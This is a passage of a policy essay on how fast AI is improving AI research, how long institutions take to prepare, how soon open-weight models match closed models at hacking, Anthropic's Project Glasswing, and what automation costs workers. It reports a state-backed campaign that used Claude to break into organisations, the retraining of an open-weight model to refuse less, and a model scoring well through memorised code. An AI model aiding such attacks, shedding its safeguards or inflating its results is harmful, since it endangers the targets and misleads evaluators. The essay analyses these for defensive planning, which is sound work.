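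METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement was a little more cautious, at roughly a doubling on well-defined tasks, with a true figure that could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

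Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories, so it does not necessarily mean that the whole industry has doubled its pace. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The result might also understate future progress if companies automate more of their research.

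METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants and don't yet hand them whole projects. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

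Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the alternative was handing rivals a roadmap, according to a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The headline figure and its interval are public, but most of the reasons for attributing it to AI are not, so the 80% deserves less weight than the 1.9. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

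The study matters for the timing test because, if progress has doubled in speed, a capability that was four years away at the old pace is now two years away. A measure that takes three years to prepare would then be ready a year after the capability arrives, instead of a year before.

It also shows how much warning time can pass before the people who need the warning hear it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to a METR passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI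 development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with one jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 within weeks, and METR's reached 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models. A government that relies on public information therefore has less warning time than the company, and it can't tell how much less.

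### When the forecasts say AI will arrive

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In her opinion essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a far larger change in how researchers work. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, because easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace.

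Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report about themselves. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on her simple model of research continuing to hold and on METR's estimate, which she had read only in redacted form.

Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI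 ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The forecasters used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gave the middle of 2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. In the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these dates counts for less because most of these methods draw on data from the same company, and METR's study influenced the forecasters more than any other source. They also say they published quickly and may have made errors.

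The same group has revised its forecasts often. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI overtaking human researchers. At the end of that year it moved its dates later, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a model date of 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their April and August forecasts moved the dates earlier again. To their credit, they publish these revisions and grade themselves. But the dates moved by several years within eleven months, and that shift is longer than the lead time of many measures, so a planner would be unwise to rely entirely on the latest forecast.

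Other experts expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the specialists and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to be better than nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The survey came before METR's study, and the institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress on benchmarks.

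A three-year measure started in November 2026 will finish in November 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right, that will probably be about two years too late for the superhuman researcher. If the median expert is right, the measure could start in the 2040s and still finish in time. Neither forecast alone gives much reason to hurry with this measure, because starting now is probably too late under the first and unnecessary under the second. The reason to hurry is that the change might arrive around 2030, between the two forecasts, and a planner who is unsure which forecasters to believe should give that possibility a fair amount of weight.

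If the fast forecasts are right, measures that take a few months are urgent because they can still be ready in time. The three-year measure may also be worth starting, because when F is close to 100%, each month of delay adds almost a full month without protection. That matters as long as the harm continues and people can still limit it. All this assumes that the forecast is for the right event. A hospital worried about being hacked needs a forecast for AI hacking tools, which could arrive long before AI that replaces researchers.

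### The argument that institutions leave time

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of these forecasts measure the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that transformative effects will take decades, because a technology changes society only after several slow steps that better models don't speed up much.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, describes four steps by which AI changes work. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users adopt the products, and people and organisations change how they work only after that. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. Building a better model is invention, building the tool is innovation, and persuading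 law firms to use it throughout their work is diffusion.

Factory electrification is the main historical example of slow adaptation. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings, production lines and workforce around electricity, which took around forty years. AI faces extra obstacles in medicine, law and transport, where a mistake can kill or ruin someone and where customers, insurers and regulators want proof that a system is safe.

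O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives a modern illustration of how far use lags behind capability. Many months after OpenAI began offering "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. The models were a click away, but most people hadn't changed their habits. The writer Derek Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising among radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation.

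Narayanan and Kapoor have also answered the objection that AI may soon improve itself. O'Reilly quotes them as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would not be an exception to these patterns. On their account, the acceleration METR has measured is in invention. Even if invention becomes ten times faster, hospitals will still need years to test, buy and learn to use the results. Their follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, responds to common misunderstandings and compares their view with *AI 2027*.

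Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the most important assumption, that very capable AI can't be developed in the lab alone. If AI has to learn a job by doing it, with real customers and real consequences, its progress depends on how quickly society lets it do that job. That limit is much weaker if a company can train it on simulated tasks. METR's study doesn't show which is true, because its index covers the well-defined tasks that are easiest to simulate.

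The argument that gradual adoption lengthens the warning time is strong for harms that require many organisations to change what they do. Mass unemployment, for instance, can't happen until employers have reorganised their work, and that reorganisation will be visible. For these harms, a planner should use a forecast of AI adoption instead of one of AI capability.

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker where a few users are enough to have a large effect. A criminal gang can use AI against a hospital without waiting for the hospital to adopt it, and Anthropic can use AI in its own laboratory before the wider economy does. Slow institutions make some of these cases worse because they are also slow to adopt protection. A hospital that takes five years to adopt any new system will take that long to adopt one that would defend it.

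Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that even if progress stopped today, the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. It offers no measurement for this. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the claim as a sign that change arrives slowly, while someone who favours early adaptation could accept it as a sign that adapting takes a long time.

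### How long preparations take

Very few people have measured how long it takes to prepare a response to AI, but such responses consist of hiring staff, writing rules, setting up agencies and building physical works, and governments have records of how long those take.

Hiring is fairly quick. The US federal government took an average of 101 days to fill a post in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Specialists may take longer to hire, and new employees need time to become useful. Making rules takes years. The US Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. Even after the EU had passed its AI Act, lawmakers postponed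 its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Infrastructure is slow to build even when nobody objects to it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical American power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years for one finished in 2008. So lead times can grow while a planner waits, especially if many others are waiting for the same engineers, equipment or permits.

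A new agency can be quicker than this suggests. Britain announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, turned it into a permanent institute that November and published the first results of its model tests in May 2024, about 13 months after the announcement. It had political support, its own money and a narrow job. It also had no power to compel companies, which would have required legislation.

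Emergencies can shorten lead times too. A new vaccine usually takes many years, but a COVID-19 vaccine was in use within a year of scientists identifying the virus. Governments paid for factories before they knew which vaccines would work, and companies overlapped stages they would normally run in sequence. But researchers had already spent years on the underlying methods and on related viruses, so counting from January 2020 leaves out much of the preparation. The case supports delaying a measure only if someone has already done the groundwork for it.

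The total lead time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, not the sum of these figures, because some steps can overlap. A ministry can recruit staff while parliament debates a law, for example. Suppose a measure needs six months to secure funding, four to hire people and 26 to build, in that order. If the ministry secures the funding and hires the staff beforehand, it cuts the lead time from 36 months to 26 without having decided to build anything. It should also allow for overruns. The workplace safety standards took anywhere from 15 months to 19 years, so a planner who uses the average will often be late even with a perfect forecast.

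### Whether later AI will do the work faster

Better AI may be a reason to wait, if it can do the preparation more quickly. Suppose replacing a hospital's software takes 36 months today, and AI that arrives in a year will halve that. A hospital that starts now with today's tools finishes in month 36, while one that waits a year finishes in month 30. In general, waiting d months gets the job done sooner if d is less than L × (1 − 1/s), where L is the number of months the job takes with today's tools and s is how many times faster the work becomes. For the hospital, the limit is 18 months.

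The saving is smaller when AI speeds up only part of the job. If 12 of the 36 months are programming and the other 24 are testing on wards, staff training and contracts, AI that programs ten times as fast cuts the total to about 25 months, and even faster programming couldn't cut it below 24. Waiting for the tenfold speedup finishes the job sooner only if the AI arrives within about 11 months.

Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, but its models improve only about twice as fast. The self-reports are probably too high, but Cotra's calculation shows that there would be a large gap even if they were accurate, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. A ministry or hospital has to wait more than a software company does, because it depends on budgets, consultations and people's willingness to change.

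The hospital can start with the contracts, training plans and ward tests, where AI won't save much time, and leave as much of the programming as possible until the end. The programming then takes a month if the better AI arrives, and the hospital has lost little if it doesn't. This works only where the steps can happen in that order, and some testing has to follow the programming.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought apply the same idea to much larger problems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. To illustrate this, they imagine the discoveries and crises of the last hundred years happening within ten, while people and institutions still deliberate at their normal speed. They list problems this could bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled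 autocracies, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people need not work on some of these problems now if far more capable AI will soon be available to help. A problem can wait if it becomes pressing only after trustworthy AI advice exists and if nothing people do beforehand would change the outcome much. Most technical puzzles about settling other star systems probably meet both conditions.

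They argue that other problems can't wait, because they arrive before AI can help or because the chance to solve them closes early. A weapon that AI makes possible may appear before AI that can defend against it. Someone who uses AI to seize power may not let others use it to take that power back. Agreements about sharing power or resources are easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead, and better advice later can't bring back that uncertainty. They recommend preparing for these cases now and getting useful AI to decision-makers sooner, so that more of the help arrives in time.

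This seems right, but it depends heavily on the AI being trustworthy. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on how fast the models are improving, a government will probably find it hard to judge whether a model's advice is sound, and learning to judge it will also take time. The same system may also be both helpful and dangerous. A model that can rewrite a hospital's software in a month can probably find the security flaws in the old version in less time, so the hospital benefits only if it gets access before attackers do. It would need that access during what researchers call the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced systems and its wide availability.

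## How much time defenders get before a dangerous capability spreads

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, was replying to people who want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed to do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and adding safeguards to the models. Toner shares their fear of catastrophic attacks but doubts that anyone can restrict a given capability for long.

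Toner's reason is that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time, which Bernardi and colleagues also stress. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

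She would therefore use the interval before a capability spreads to build protection against it. Once a closed model can break into the hospitals' old software, the hospitals know that the danger is real, but not how soon criminals will have the same ability. If a protective measure takes longer than that interval, the hospitals have to start it before the capability appears, based on a forecast.

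Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release for a while and forecasting dangerous capabilities before they appear. She doesn't promise that this will be enough, particularly if several threats arrive at once. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### What shortens the buffer

For most purposes the buffer ends when someone releases an open-weight model with the capability. More people can then run it as hardware requirements fall. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

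Theft can end the buffer much sooner. Bernardi and colleagues cite Meta's Llama, which leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the claim remains unproven. If it is true, selling access to a closed model helps competitors catch up even when its weights stay secret.

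Some attackers don't need to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which it could do only because Claude runs on computers it controls.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

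A model's weights are a file of numbers. When the developer keeps the file private, every request passes through its systems, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer releases the file, anyone who downloads it can run the model without contacting the developer. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A court could order websites to take the file down, which would slow new downloads but not affect copies already on private computers.

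Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers altered Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, so that it refused less but still did most of its normal work.

The permanence of an open-weight release also has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can take the model away. Defenders who can't get into a restricted programme can use it too. But a developer that withholds the weights can still release them later, while a release can't be undone, an asymmetry that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described. Z.ai itself delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

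### The lag in cyber capabilities

Researchers have measured defenders' lead time most carefully for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring ten years of security experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

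AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated networks had no human defenders and none of the alarms that a well-protected company would have, so the results are a better guide to the models' relative strength than to real break-ins. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

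Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, then finds when the best closed model first reached an open model's current score. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch's scores have wide margins of error. It scored the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 at 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

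Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of a closed model released four months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months. The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence because they tested many of the same models, though they used different tasks.

The lag can change abruptly when one company makes a large advance. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. AISI warned that its own estimate was not a prediction of how soon open models would match that jump. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found the open-weight Kimi K3 still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

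GLM-5.3 came out in August. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that benchmark, the buffer lasted about four months. Epoch's broader index shows a longer lag. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models, because it sells closed ones.

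A third test gives some support to both views. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. But in a separate test of the model's ability to find flaws in public code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate what a model can do with software it has never seen.

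I would not average these figures for planning. A hospital that expects to have seven months to prepare but gets four is exposed for three months, whereas underestimating the time by three months does it little harm.

### How long a repair takes

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the software's maintainers write a fix, and users install the fix. The industry convention, which Anthropic follows, is to keep a new flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

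Users then take time to install fixes. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers. Organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them after a fix became available, and about 8% were still unrepaired after a year.

If a maintainer uses the full 90 days and users install the fix at that pace, half of the affected systems are still unpatched 145 days after the discovery, or almost five months. A buffer of seven months would be long enough for most systems to be patched in time, but with four months most would still be unpatched, even if defenders had found the flaw on the first day the closed model existed. Slow patching has already harmed hospitals in an attack that did not involve AI. Microsoft published a fix for the Windows flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the 2017 attack, which still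 disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, according to the National Audit Office.

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For such flaws, defenders have the time between a fix's publication and its installation, however far open models trail in general.

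### What early access achieved in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations responsible for critical software access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in that software before attackers gained a similar capability.

Mozilla has had the clearest success. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, according to Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271, The Next Web reports in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs of all kinds in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla partly credits its own improved techniques for steering the models and filtering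 their output.

Glasswing's partners together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws they found were repaired.

Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, where Anthropic scans the code itself and publishes a ledger. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to dashboard text reproduced by Openwall (2026). The security company VulnCheck calculated in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger held 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by early November. Almost 12,000 of those findings and 15 of those fixes had been added since September.

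Most of the findings behind the 0.6% repair rate had never reached anyone who could repair them. In its September count, VulnCheck found that only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. The 202 fixes recorded at the time come to about 8% of those. That is still very low after five months, and it suggests a shortage of people to check findings and write fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to a news story reposted on longform.social.

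The ledger also leaves out a good deal, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without recording the fixes there (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum for the whole project, and outsiders cannot tell how much higher the true figure is.

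### Whether early defence was cheaper

Adapting early was probably cheaper for Firefox than adapting late would have been. Mozilla can write a fix once and send it to hundreds of millions of users, whereas a late response would mean doing the same work in a hurry while criminals were already using the flaws. But to calculate the return, we would need to know both how much Mozilla spent and what attacks it avoided, and we may never know the attacks.

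Mozilla's Bobby Holley makes the stronger claim that defenders benefit in the long run when flaws are easy to find. It used to be worthwhile for attackers to spend months on a single flaw that nobody else knew about. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them all first. This depends on defenders removing flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones and better models expose more. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in a browser that Opus 4.6 had searched weeks earlier, so defenders will probably have to repeat the search with each new generation of models.

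The case is weaker for open-source projects with few staff, because finding a flaw early helps little if nobody repairs it before attackers can find it too. The programmer jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. Giving maintainers more money before April would have been a cheap way to prepare for a faster response.

Many organisations also have weaknesses that no software supplier can fix for them. The security start-up Armadin tested its clients' live systems by attacking them with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* reports that in more than 70% of them, Armadin reached a critical outcome in three steps or fewer without a valid login. The 88% of severe flaws that vendor advisories didn't cover were mostly faults in software the clients had written themselves, or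 products they had set up badly. By Armadin's count, the clients could fix 93% of the severe weaknesses themselves. Armadin sells such tests and didn't disclose how many clients it had examined, so the percentages may not apply widely.

These tests show what AI can do against real systems, but they don't measure how often criminals use it to attack them. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Early repairs may have kept that number low, or attackers may have had easier ways to break in.

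AISI says its findings reinforce the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Basic security is the easiest early spending to justify, because changing an exposed password or taking an admin page off the public internet is cheap and also stops attackers who don't use AI.

### Objections to early access

When more organisations have a dangerous model, attackers have more places to steal access to it or a list of unrepaired flaws. But the flaws exist either way, and on current estimates an open-weight model will be able to find many of them within months. Early access therefore makes sense when the recipients can repair most of what they find before then. Where they repair only 8%, the list itself becomes a liability, and they would do better to search for fewer flaws and finish the repairs.

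Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Secrecy like this reduces the risk but makes the results harder to check, which is Schneier's complaint about Anthropic.

Early access can also favour large firms. In October Anthropic opened its programme to more applicants, including open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Only organisations can apply for permission to run authorised attacks. The least restricted tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together. Small firms benefit when a large one repairs software that everybody uses, but they get no such help with programs they wrote themselves.

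Some of the checking also falls on maintainers who didn't ask for it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A developer whose programme sends such reports could pay for the checking or include a tested fix with each one.

### Why biology is different

A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, but even a buffer several times as long as the one for cyber would be too short to develop most vaccines from scratch.

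Attackers also face delays in biology, since they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as instructions. Several of the defences Toner lists, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, target these needs. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Governments can buy protective equipment fairly quickly, but they would need to start on broad-spectrum antivirals and spare vaccine factories well before they know which pathogen to expect.

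## What early and late adjustment cost workers

Hospitals and software companies have to prepare before attackers gain a new capability, whereas workers are buffered by normal turnover. An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job if it shrinks no faster than people leave it by retiring, moving away or changing careers.

### Why the speed of job loss matters

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers. Each year 4% of them retire or leave for other work, and employers have stopped hiring because AI is taking over some of the tasks. If the number of workers employers need falls by 40% over ten years, about 66,500 people will remain for 60,000 jobs, so employers will have to lay off about 6,500. If the same fall takes two years, about 92,000 people will remain, and employers will have to lay off about 32,000.

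These are minimum figures, since they assume employers keep surplus staff until the end. Cutting in equal yearly steps raises them to about 7,200 and 32,800. Employers can avoid layoffs if their staffing needs fall by no more than 4% a year, but a 40% fall would then take twelve and a half years.

Another drawback of the slow path is that employers hire nobody for a decade, when they would normally hire 4,000 people a year to replace those who leave. On the fast path, they finish cutting jobs after two years, then hire 2,400 people a year to keep the occupation at its new size.

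| Over ten years | Laid off | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays the same | 0 | 40,000 |
| Demand falls 40% over ten years | 6,500 | 0 |
| Demand falls 40% over two years | 32,000 | 19,000 |

The slow path prevents about 26,000 layoffs, but it also removes 19,000 openings, a loss that doesn't appear in layoff statistics. Some of those openings would have gone to people who had just lost their jobs, and many of the rest to young people.

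Employers who see a sudden fall coming can adjust early, but they face much the same trade-off. If they foresee the two-year fall three years ahead and stop hiring at once, they lay off about 21,500 people instead of 32,000. But by the time the fall begins they have left 11,500 posts empty, roughly one for each layoff they avoid. If the fall never comes, they have turned those people away without preventing any layoffs.

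### What a lost job costs

Being laid off can reduce a person's earnings for decades. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings over the long run.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose, on average, the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. A sudden wave of automation could therefore put more people out of work and also increase each person's loss, because more of them would be competing for new jobs.

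Whole regions can also take a long time to recover. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that the American areas hit hardest by Chinese import competition still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, even though that competition had stopped growing around 2010.

People change occupation slowly. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that American workers left routine jobs, the easiest kind to automate, at 2.7% a year, and left work disrupted by Chinese imports at 1.8% a year. At those rates, half the workers in routine jobs would still be there after about 26 years, and half of those in import-disrupted work after about 39. They cite an estimate that people who held routine jobs in 1985 earned 16% less by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations.

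The first estimates for AI resemble those for earlier waves of automation. Goldman Sachs examined Americans who had lost jobs in occupations and industries where AI was most likely to be responsible. Those laid off since 2025 searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The bank had to infer AI's role from occupation and industry because the survey it used doesn't record whether AI caused a dismissal.

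Young people who miss a first job also lose income, though each probably loses less. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap faded over ten years. That adds up to roughly half a year's pay.

These figures allow a crude comparison of the two paths. If each layoff costs 1.4 years' pay and each missing job costs a young person half a year's pay, the slow path costs about 29,000 years' pay and the fast one about 55,000, or about 100,000 if it comes with high unemployment. So the slow path is still cheaper with young people included. The comparison leaves out whatever society gains from earlier automation, and it assumes that young people who can't enter one occupation eventually do well in another.

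The American telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with mechanical switches between the world wars. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that later generations of young women were about as likely to work as before, because secretarial and restaurant jobs were growing. Existing operators did worse, and ten years later they were more likely to have a lower-paid job or no job. Young people may find it harder to switch occupations this time if AI weakens demand in many office occupations at once.

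### The evidence from 2026

So far, the American labour market looks more like the slow path. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

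The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found the same pattern inside firms that adopted AI programming tools, which hired fewer early-career workers from outside but didn't let more people go. German industry adjusted to robots in a similar way, whereas automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers. The 2026 study doesn't show what happened across the whole economy, because firms that adopt AI may grow at their competitors' expense or hire people those competitors would have hired.

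Economists disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring AI has caused. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of it than AI does. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and teach, so firms may prefer experienced workers. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

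Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. When they considered AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they considered the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

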